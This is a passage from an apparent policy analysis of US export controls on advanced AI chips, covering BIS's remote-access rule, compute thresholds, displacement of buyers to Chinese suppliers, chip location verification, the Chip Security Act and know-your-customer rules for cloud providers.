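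If chips move from a permitted use to a prohibited one after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its own licence. An operator may need one even if it had no part in importing the chips, and WilmerHale found no exception for operators with American parent companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient in writing about the requirement and keep a record of the warning. The control does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

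BIS exempts computing power used only for recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it, because one passage in the preamble implies that operators of these systems will need a licence after 90 days.

### Five countries without a threshold

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement has no minimum quantity, so a Malaysian university's order of eight H100s needs a licence unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies. For these countries, BIS has given up one of the main advantages of a threshold, which is exempting small buyers.

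Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need this licence, but their suppliers must report to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what goes into a report: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports amount to a chip registry for American companies in five countries. Licence applications should give BIS similar information about other lawful buyers there. Malaysia's trade minister asked the United States for such a list, but the reports go only to BIS.

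BIS can add countries, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter controls against governments that tolerate evasion. A third part of the rule gives factories fewer ways to treat advanced chips as uncontrolled when the designer is from China or certain other countries.

Law firms describe the United Arab Emirates' position differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it among the countries that face a new licence requirement. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says the rule preserves the favourable treatment BIS gave the country in July 2026. Both say a supplier must get a licence unless everyone who receives or uses the chips is on a list of approved entities. The second description fits BIS's own summary better, because the Emirates are not among the five added countries it names. If that description is right, BIS will presume that it should approve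 applications for the Emirates, which it does not do for Malaysia.

### Ninety days, and doubts about the law

A data centre that was already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date may not be enough. Legal 500 notes that BIS hasn't explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer by the deadline, or which factors will decide a case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period.

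BIS may also lack the legal power to do all of this. It used to advise companies that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed it. BIS now relies on the argument that a new use of the chips is itself a transfer of the chips. If a court rejected that argument, companies would probably still need a licence to export chips, because licensing exports is BIS's ordinary work. The duties of an operator that imported nothing and only took on a new customer look more vulnerable.

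BIS's account of what its rules already required is also disputed. Since 2023 it has required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. It now maintains that this always included chips in a data centre where such a company rents more than half of the computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. National Law Review mocks BIS for presenting a new rule as a long-standing one. Operators who followed the earlier advice would have good reason to feel misled, and they may be less willing to share information with BIS.

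### A treaty that would start at 16 chips

All four American designs leave room for thousands of H100-equivalents somewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a far lower limit. Its draft treaty would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or two ordinary servers' worth of H100s, to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it.

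The two thresholds follow from different fears. A regulator can work one out by choosing the largest training run it would tolerate without oversight and the time such a run should take:

cluster speed = operations in the training run ÷ (seconds available × share of peak speed achieved)

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at their peak 8-bit speed, so they would need a year to reach that limit, or two and a half years at a more realistic 40% of peak speed. A government would therefore have some time to discover a small hidden cluster before the cluster exceeded the limit.

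By the same calculation, a data centre at BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP performs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8 bits. Running at 40% of this, it could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a little over six months. A run of 10²⁶, the level that President Biden's executive order required developers to report, would take more than five years. BIS has not published such a calculation, and WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low. But even without training a frontier system, a company could do a great deal with 750 H100s, including running existing models for many users.

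### One order under each design

An example order shows how much the designs differ. A Malaysian company orders 1,000 B300s (54 million TPP, or about 2,300 H100-equivalents) for a data centre in Malaysia. It plans to rent 300 of the chips to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the order would have been twice the annual allowance for one customer, so the company would have needed a licence. Malaysia's allocation would have covered 14 orders of this size through the end of 2027. Under the draft of early 2026, the order would be exactly at the lower threshold, or at half of it if a GB300 counts as two B300s.

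The January 2026 rule doesn't apply because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the buyer were in China, the 50% limit still wouldn't matter, because a B300 is too fast to qualify for case-by-case review. BIS would presume that it should refuse the sale of even one. An order for 1,000 H200s could qualify for case-by-case review if shipments to China were still below half of those to American customers.

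Under the November rule, the supplier needs a licence for two independent reasons. The chips are going to a non-American company in Malaysia, and a tenant whose ultimate parent is Chinese is renting 300 B300s, whose combined TPP of 16.2 million is above the threshold. If the tenant rented only 200, with a TPP of 10.8 million, only the first reason would apply. If the data centre were also in Germany, the supplier would need no licence. If the Malaysian data centre had an American owner and the tenant still rented 300, only the second reason would apply.

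The order is more than 140 times the draft treaty's limit, so the treaty would require monitoring of the data centre, whoever owned it or rented the chips.

The November rule is the only American design whose threshold depends on who rents the chips. This makes it better suited to a market where leading developers own little of their hardware. It also means that a supplier can't tell from its own invoice whether it needs a licence, although it could have under the AI Diffusion Rule.

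### How a threshold ages

As chips get faster, a fixed threshold allows fewer of them. For each of three thresholds, the table gives the smallest number of each chip that exceeds it.

| Chip | 12 million TPP | 26.9 million TPP | 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 1,700 | 17 |
| B200 | 334 | 748 | 8 |
| B300 | 223 | 499 | 8 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, and four racks exceed 12 million TPP. If a chip were three times as fast, 75 would be enough, or about one rack. The draft treaty's limit also allows fewer chips as they get faster. It permits two servers with eight H100s each, but a single server with eight B300s exceeds it. The B200 and B300 have the same entry in the last column because they are about equally fast at 8 bits.

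Because chips improve, a fixed threshold affects more buyers each year. A company that replaces 300 H100s with 300 B300s goes from 4.7 million to 16.2 million TPP. Raising the threshold as chips improve would keep the paperwork limited to the biggest buyers, but training methods improve too, which is a reason to lower it.

If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a government that wanted its threshold to keep covering the same abilities would have to lower it from 758 H100s to about 250 after one year and 84 after two. After three and a half years, the threshold would be 16, the draft treaty's number. The trend may well slow down, but at this rate only a few years of progress separate BIS's rule from the treaty.

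Lower thresholds cost more because small buyers usually far outnumber large ones. In a hypothetical market of 2 million chips, 10 buyers have 100,000 chips each, 100 have 5,000 each and 10,000 have 50 each.

| Threshold | Applications | Share of chips covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 chips | 110 | 75% |
| 16 chips | 10,110 | 100% |

If each application took officials 20 hours, the middle threshold would take 2,200 hours, a little more than one person's working year. The lowest would also cover the last quarter of the chips, but it would take about 202,000 hours and more than 100 officials. A government worried only about frontier training would hardly think this worthwhile, but one worried about what a small group could do with 50 chips might, since it wants to find small buyers.

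The number of licence applications also understates the work required under the November rule. To show that a sale needs no licence, a supplier has to know how much computing power the data centre provides to Chinese-owned customers, so even a data centre with no such customers has to prove that it has none. The supplier must also send the written warning with every shipment it makes without a licence. In effect, BIS requires record-keeping even for sales that need no licence.

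## The case that controls send buyers to less regulated suppliers

American chip companies and their trade associations began opposing the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS had published it. They argued that foreign customers who couldn't get enough American chips would buy from somebody else, probably a Chinese company. If they are right, the United States would lose sales and also find it harder to learn who has powerful chips and to influence what they do with them.

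The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, made this argument in a filing to BIS. The rule gave most countries outside the group of close allies the same cap, so Luxembourg could import as much as India. A single large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation. Expecting this, customers would apply early and ask for more than they needed, partly to keep competitors out, and those who got nothing would look for other suppliers. The association noted that Alibaba and Huawei were already expanding their cloud businesses in emerging markets. It predicted that customers would switch to other suppliers "even if those alternatives are less advanced and secure than U.S. technology".

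Others made the same case more bluntly. In a letter published by SIIA (2024), several trade associations warned that caps would "cede the market for important global digital infrastructure to U.S. adversaries". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, thought that making countries choose between the United States and China would strengthen China's position. Nvidia said the rule "threatens to squander America's hard-won technological advantage". Ginn (2025), who runs the American data centre company Hydra Host, wrote in *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* that holding back American chips only helps Huawei.

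Nvidia also lobbied against the rule of November 2026, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Singapore's government has been more guarded. Two of its ministries said they were talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access", as Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei* reports. For now, Singapore is asking for American chips without threatening to replace them.

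The argument has supporters inside the US government too. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes President Trump warning in July 2025 that the United States might "force our partners into a rival technology". His administration issued the November rule sixteen months later. According to Wright's *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (2026), the press reported on the same day that the administration was preparing to name Nvidia a "national champion" and support the company's sales abroad.

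Most of these critics have money at stake. Nvidia said in July 2026 that a bill to restrict remote access could have "a material impact on our business", according to Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*, and ITIF's supporters include corporations. Some supporters of controls also have a stake, such as the AI developer Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. The argument has to be judged on evidence, and the Diffusion Rule provides none, because BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

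### What the argument depends on

Four things have to be true for a control to do more harm than good in this way. Buyers must still want the chips when they are harder or more expensive to get. Another supplier must be able to provide them. The government must know less about that supplier's customers, or have less influence over them. And that loss of knowledge or influence must outweigh whatever the control achieves.

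Demand in China survived the export ban. As sales there fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review, and data centres in the region rented computing power to Chinese companies. *China Is Racing to Exploit an Nvidia Loophole* (Wright, 2026) describes Chinese companies turning to foreign cloud providers in November 2026 because they expected tighter rules.

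But these companies were responding to a ban. If demand also persists under a registry or a licence, the price of chips or rented computing power from suppliers the rules don't cover should rise and stay higher, compared with prices in markets the rules don't affect. This part of the argument fails if buyers postpone projects or make do with fewer chips, and those suppliers' prices don't rise.

The demand that moved to Southeast Asia was still for American chips. Chinese companies evidently found it worthwhile to rent Nvidia's chips abroad rather than rely on Chinese ones, which makes it harder to believe that another maker could easily take Nvidia's place.

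The Semiconductor Industry Association sensibly proposed that, before controlling a product, the government should verify whether foreign products "comparable in quality and in sufficient quantities" are available. On quality, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged Huawei to be at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and unable to replace it in the short term. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that the latest Chinese chips nominally matched American ones in computing power, but were difficult to produce and needed much more electricity.

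The quantity China can produce may have changed since then. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect China to be able to print millions of high-end pieces of silicon for AI chips this year. The number of finished chips could be lower, because they also need memory and packaging.

Even if the chips are good enough, they may already have buyers. Suppose Huawei makes 100,000 chips a year and has customers for all of them. If a Thai company switches from Nvidia to Huawei and gets 1,000 chips, other customers get 1,000 fewer. The Thai company has left the monitored channel, but the number of unmonitored chips in the world has not changed. It rises only if Huawei makes more chips in response. Evidence of such a rise would be large exports of Chinese chips to the affected countries while customers in China still get as many as they otherwise would have.

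A new supplier may be less closely monitored by one government but not by another. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD is still covered by the same American rules, while one who switches to Huawei drops out of BIS's records. Malaysia could still keep track of that buyer if it decided to record every AI chip. The Chinese government may know a good deal about Huawei's customers, but that is of little help to the US government. A practical test would be to sample buyers who have switched and check whether the government can still find out, within a month for example, how many chips they have and who uses them.

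A government might lose oversight of buyers who move to less regulated suppliers. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. American officials suspected that chips were going to China, which the company denies. According to the official account in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), they opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by June 2025. Had Megaspeed bought from Huawei, American officials would have had no cooperative supplier to ask for records and no way to stop the next delivery.

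The case also shows that this influence is limited, because officials had to suspect a company before they knew to ask Nvidia about it, and a customer can buy a great many chips before that happens. With a registry, officials might have noticed the purchases earlier.

### When a registry does harm

A registry costs a government information only when it drives away buyers whom the government could already identify. The government ends up knowing more if

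chips newly on record > chips lost from sight

Monitoring gives the government a record of chips bought by buyers it could not identify before, provided they stay with monitored suppliers. The government loses track of chips when buyers it could already identify move to less monitored suppliers. If it could not identify any buyers before, it loses no information when half of them leave, and it gains a record of the chips bought by the half who stay.

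Suppose buyers purchase 100,000 chips a year, and those who buy 5,000 of them leave when a registry opens. The result depends on what the government could see beforehand.

| Chips visible before | Visible chips whose buyers leave | Newly on record | Lost from sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95,000 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 76,000 | 1,000 |
| 95,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the middle case, the registry would do harm only if the government cared more than 76 times as much about each chip it lost as about each chip it gained. In the last case, the gains and losses cancel out if all chips matter equally. But the buyers who leave are probably more worth watching than the average buyer, so the registry would most likely be a mistake in that case. These conclusions assume that the registry's entries are accurate.

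Malaysia seems to fit the first row of the table, since its trade minister told Parliament that the government didn't know who was importing the chips. The United States belongs further down because it can ask Nvidia, though how far down is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that a server maker typically knows the end user even when it sells through a distributor, because it has to understand the data centre's network and power supply. If so, American officials could already get many end users' names by asking, and a registry would mainly save them time and expose inconsistencies. But the more suppliers already know, the more information officials lose access to when a customer leaves for a less monitored supplier.

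Influence also matters to the comparison, because a buyer unknown to the government may still depend on the supplier for repairs, software and the next generation of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia now requires official partners to join its tracking system and limits how much of their business can come from Chinese clients. A company that leaves Nvidia escapes such conditions, and a buyer with no American chips is also free of the legal conditions attached to them. A full calculation would therefore count chips lost to other suppliers if they had been visible or open to influence, even in a country with no records.

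I would be cautious about giving much weight to influence over individual buyers in a country without records, because officials can't easily tell a supplier to stop serving a customer they can't name. Influence over a whole country is an exception. The United States can threaten to stop exports to Malaysia without knowing who the buyers are, but the threat weakens as Malaysian companies switch to other chips. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) names leverage in negotiations with other countries as one of the rule's three aims, along with control of the technology and promotion of American products.

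The industry's warnings were mostly about controls stronger than a registry. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained about record-keeping and thought a complicated rule would itself make other suppliers more attractive. But the main reason it gave for why customers would leave was the country caps.

### When a licence does harm

A licence can keep chips from dangerous buyers, so its benefits go beyond information. Call the benefit of keeping one unit of computing power from such a buyer b, and the cost of losing sight of and influence over one unit that moves to another supplier c. With a displacement rate of D, measured in computing power, each unit that the licence removes is a net reduction of only 1 − D. The licence does more good than harm if

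b × (1 − D) > c × D, or equivalently D < b ÷ (b + c)

Suppose a licence requirement stops dangerous buyers from purchasing 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they replace 3,000 of them with chips from an unmonitored maker. The displacement rate is 30%, so the buyers have 7,000 fewer H100-equivalents and the government has lost track of 3,000. If losing track of one unit does as much harm as denying one does good, the requirement is worthwhile at any displacement rate below 50%. If losing track of a unit does three times as much harm, the break-even rate is 25%, and the requirement does more harm than good.

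If the government could neither see nor influence these buyers to begin with, c is zero, and the licence helps as long as displacement is below 100%. The formula leaves out paperwork, lost sales and the information in licence applications, so policymakers would need to account for them in a real decision.

The industry's case is much stronger when a control affects buyers who pose no danger. Suppose a country cap removes 10,000 H100-equivalents from the controlled channel, but only 1,000 of them were for buyers the government worries about. If 30% of each group's lost purchases move to other suppliers, the cap keeps 700 H100-equivalents from the buyers of concern and sends orders for 3,000 to other suppliers. If the benefit of each unit kept from those buyers (b) still equals the harm of each unit bought elsewhere (c), the total harm is more than four times the benefit.

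A defender of the cap would reply that 2,700 of those 3,000 went to harmless buyers, and that losing track of them hardly matters. If only the worrying buyers count, the cap denies them 700 and leaves 300 untracked, so it passes. The Semiconductor Industry Association and its opponents can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the policy, because they differ on whether a hospital in Luxembourg using American chips is a matter of national security. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, evidently thought market share mattered most. CSIS quotes the question he would ask of any proposed export control: "What maximizes our global market share?"

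### Do controls pay for China's chip industry?

Critics think displacement grows over time, whereas the calculation so far treats it as fixed. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips, and programmers get used to writing software for them. Nvidia, having lost those sales, has less to spend on research. A licence that passes the test with 30% displacement in its first year might fail it a few years later, when Huawei can replace most of what the licence withholds. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this argument. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues that tighter chip controls are counterproductive even though Chinese military bodies have sought Nvidia's chips.

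ITIF (2025) concludes that the controls accelerated China's efforts to catch up, citing Huawei's own chips as evidence. In 2019 TSMC manufactured Huawei's Ascend 910 in Taiwan. After the United States restricted Huawei's access to foreign suppliers, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making the Ascend 910B.

This history could equally be read as a delay for Huawei. ITIF itself describes the 910B as only slightly better than the original 910. Between 2020 and 2022, Nvidia went from the A100 to the H100, which has about three times the computing power. But Huawei ended those years with a Chinese factory making its AI chips, which it might not have looked for otherwise, and that may matter more in the long run than the lost time.

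The history also involves a different kind of control. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC made its chips harder to produce and gave it no new customers. Restricting Nvidia's sales to China did give Huawei customers, but those restrictions began only in October 2022, when the 910B already existed. Balbontin (2025), in *Backfire*, likewise argues that Huawei is more innovative than before the United States tried to cut off its supplies, but his evidence is mainly about telecoms equipment and is only a before-and-after comparison.

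Defenders of the controls usually reply that China would support its chipmakers whatever the United States did. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, long before the restrictions on AI chips. In 2025 Chinese officials reportedly discouraged large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell them. If the government reserves part of the market for Huawei anyway, American controls add less to Huawei's revenue than the critics think.

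The controls probably still bring Huawei business that subsidies alone would not. Many operators of AI systems in China prefer Nvidia's chips for their performance and reliability, according to Tom's Hardware, so some of Huawei's customers would presumably have bought from Nvidia if they could.

More revenue may not help Huawei produce many more chips, however, if it can't get the machines it needs. Fedasiuk and Torres stress that Chinese factories depend on several hundred imported lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon. They want the United States and its allies to restrict sales, upgrades and servicing of these machines. If such restrictions held, extra orders would mostly raise Huawei's prices for the first few years. The critics' prediction would be much more plausible if the restrictions failed, because Huawei could then spend the extra revenue on expansion.

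The loss to American research is also easy to overstate. ITIF (2025) models what would happen if American chip companies lost the Chinese market entirely, but acknowledges that actual controls have been far narrower. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can often sell the chips it can't sell in China to other customers. The lost sales would cost Nvidia more if supply caught up with demand.

The H200 sales to China that the United States has permitted since January 2026 could help settle the dispute. If Huawei sells fewer chips or cuts its investment when Chinese companies can freely choose H200s, the controls were probably helping Huawei. If Beijing keeps the orders with domestic suppliers, Huawei's growth owes more to Chinese policy than to American restrictions.

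## The case for following chips and their users after the sale

Chip companies object that controls on purchases drive customers away. Some supporters of controls object instead that the purchase is the wrong time to monitor. An AI chip can run for years after the sale, and in that time its owner can resell it, move it to another country or rent it to a new customer every week. Even a perfect record of first sales would not include these later changes.

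Chip smuggling usually involves a distributor or shell company in a third country that imported the chips legally, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the American seller is liable for what a reseller does next only if it knew of the plan. The reseller is liable under US law wherever it is, but proving a violation may require its records and a visit to its premises, and both usually depend on a foreign government's help.

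Supporters of this view therefore want to check where chips are and who is using them.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Each modern AI chip holds a secret key that it can use to prove its identity. In delay-based location verification, a landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark times the reply. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.

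Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200,000 km a second

Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, assuming the signal travels no faster than it would through fibre. The chip may be much closer, since internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues.

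IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* works through an example using measured delays between data centres. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, so a chip in Tokyo must be within 933 km of Osaka. The nearest part of China is roughly 960 km away, so the chip can't be there. From Shanghai the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A circle with that radius around Osaka covers Japan and nearly all of China, so the measurement doesn't prove that the chip is in China. But an owner who had registered it in Tokyo would have to explain why the signal took five times as long as it should.

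A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away. IAPS notes that a message from Seoul to Shanghai and back takes about 356 milliseconds on average, a similar time to one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times farther away.

With several landmarks, the chip must lie where their circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) illustrates. IAPS surveyed delay-based methods and found a precision of about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the method would typically identify only the country, though a landmark very close to the chip could locate it much more precisely. Country-level precision would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it might not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which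 is just across a narrow strait.

These figures mostly come from work on locating computers in general. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, but neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald report how accurate it was in that demonstration. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, Nvidia has since developed its own optional software, which can indicate which country a chip is in, about as accurately as other internet services.

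The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' software would cost under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation, spent so much on Nvidia chips in two years that $12.5 million is about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

### What the location leaves out

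Location verification does not show who is using a chip. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Even a perfect location check on the chips it rented out in Malaysia would only have confirmed that they were where the paperwork said. The check would also miss a resale if the chips stayed in the same building.

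A chip also cannot respond while it is in a crate or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method would not detect diversion in transit until someone installed the chips. Even then, a smuggler would be unlikely to connect them to a landmark, so the sign of a problem would often be a missing response. Officials can notice a missing response only if they know which chips should respond, which is another reason to keep a registry.

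Researchers disagree about how well the method would withstand a determined opponent. IAPS concluded that it would deter most cheats but that technologically capable ones could distort the measurements. In one study it cites, false readings from a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, add that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising chips by quirks of their hardware rather than by a key, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, even against buyers backed by a government. Their rating is a judgement, not a test result, so the more cautious assessment seems better founded.

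Inspectors can also visit, but visits are expensive and can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that inspectors were shown non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random from a registry and asking their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips routinely, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips, so occasional requests would disturb them very little. The embassies, however, would need secure storage and trained staff.

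### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some check of this kind compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced it in the House. The original version gave the government 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It also required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that someone had moved, diverted or tampered with a chip.

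The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version 42 to 0 in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether a chip has been diverted, as far as practicable with techniques available at enactment.

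It could be software, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, takes this to mean that Commerce could choose audits and never require location checks. She also objects to the word "periodic", because owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare. Avellar and Grunewald describe the bill as requiring location verification, which fits the original wording better than the version Rehman quotes.

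Chip makers have attacked the bill on two grounds, one of which is feasibility. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 the association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full technical review before any legislation. Critics also doubted that the original deadline could be met, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years.

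The objection that location checks aren't technically feasible is much weaker now. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documents, its processors already contain the key needed for these checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, quotes Nvidia describing them as "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, much the same, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by Newsroom America.

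On 30 November 2026, Nvidia imposed location checks on non-US "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). These companies must install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which uses communication delays, among other data, to check where the chips are. The software can then support BIS's audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

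Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about half a per cent of the 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

The other objection is that foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or hidden access. The bill requires neither, and a delay measurement doesn't expose the data on the chip, but this may not reassure customers. If location checks do drive customers away, the foreign neoclouds that Nvidia now requires to install its software should start moving orders to makers without such checks,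 and faster than customers who don't have to install it. The requirement is only days old, so there is no evidence yet.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Supporters proposed adding it in July 2026, and by November the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that lawmakers were circulating revised wording and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

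Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, also endorsed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%. The Chip Security Act was not law as of 3 December. If Congress passes it this month with the deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

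### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud providers are better placed than chip makers to know who is using a chip. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed requiring these providers to know their customers, as banks already must. A provider would identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would be high enough to spare customers who aren't developing frontier models, and the government would adjust it as the technology changed. Egan and Heim see an advantage over controlling sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip.

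In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded that cloud providers can estimate whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the work has used, from information they mostly have already and without reading the customer's data. Providers can work out the amount of computation from their own records of how many chips the customer used and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues also proposed that providers verify what customers declare and act against those who break the rules.

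A customer who rents 10,000 H100s and achieves 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. After 146 days, the total would pass 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. The provider could report this use well before then.

If the customer rented half the chips from each of two providers, each would see only half the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

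The provider must also find out who the customer really is, because a barred company may secretly own it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend searching corporate records for hidden owners in high-risk cases, but rate this as only moderately effective because the records are often incomplete. Checking whether a customer's declared use fits its business is even less effective, since a front company can have a plausible business.

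### American attempts to regulate cloud access

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the small ones that Egan and Heim's threshold would have exempted. American customers would not have been checked. Providers and resellers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction that let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

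The reporting duty came from Biden's executive order and lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked that order. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in 2021, so BIS could have gone ahead with them, but it appears never to have issued a final rule. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a much milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

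The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls from the movement of chips to their use over a network. It would let BIS regulate remote access that threatens national security or foreign policy interests. The bill itself would not require anyone to check customers, so BIS would have to write those rules. JPMorgan thinks the bill could lead to Asian cloud providers having to verify their customers and obtain licences, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The House has passed the bill, but as of November 2026 the Senate had not.

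BIS issued its November rule without waiting for the bill. The bill would give such rules a firmer legal basis and could also let BIS extend them to data centres in the United States. Congress might instead pass a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which is also a candidate for the defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that this version would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

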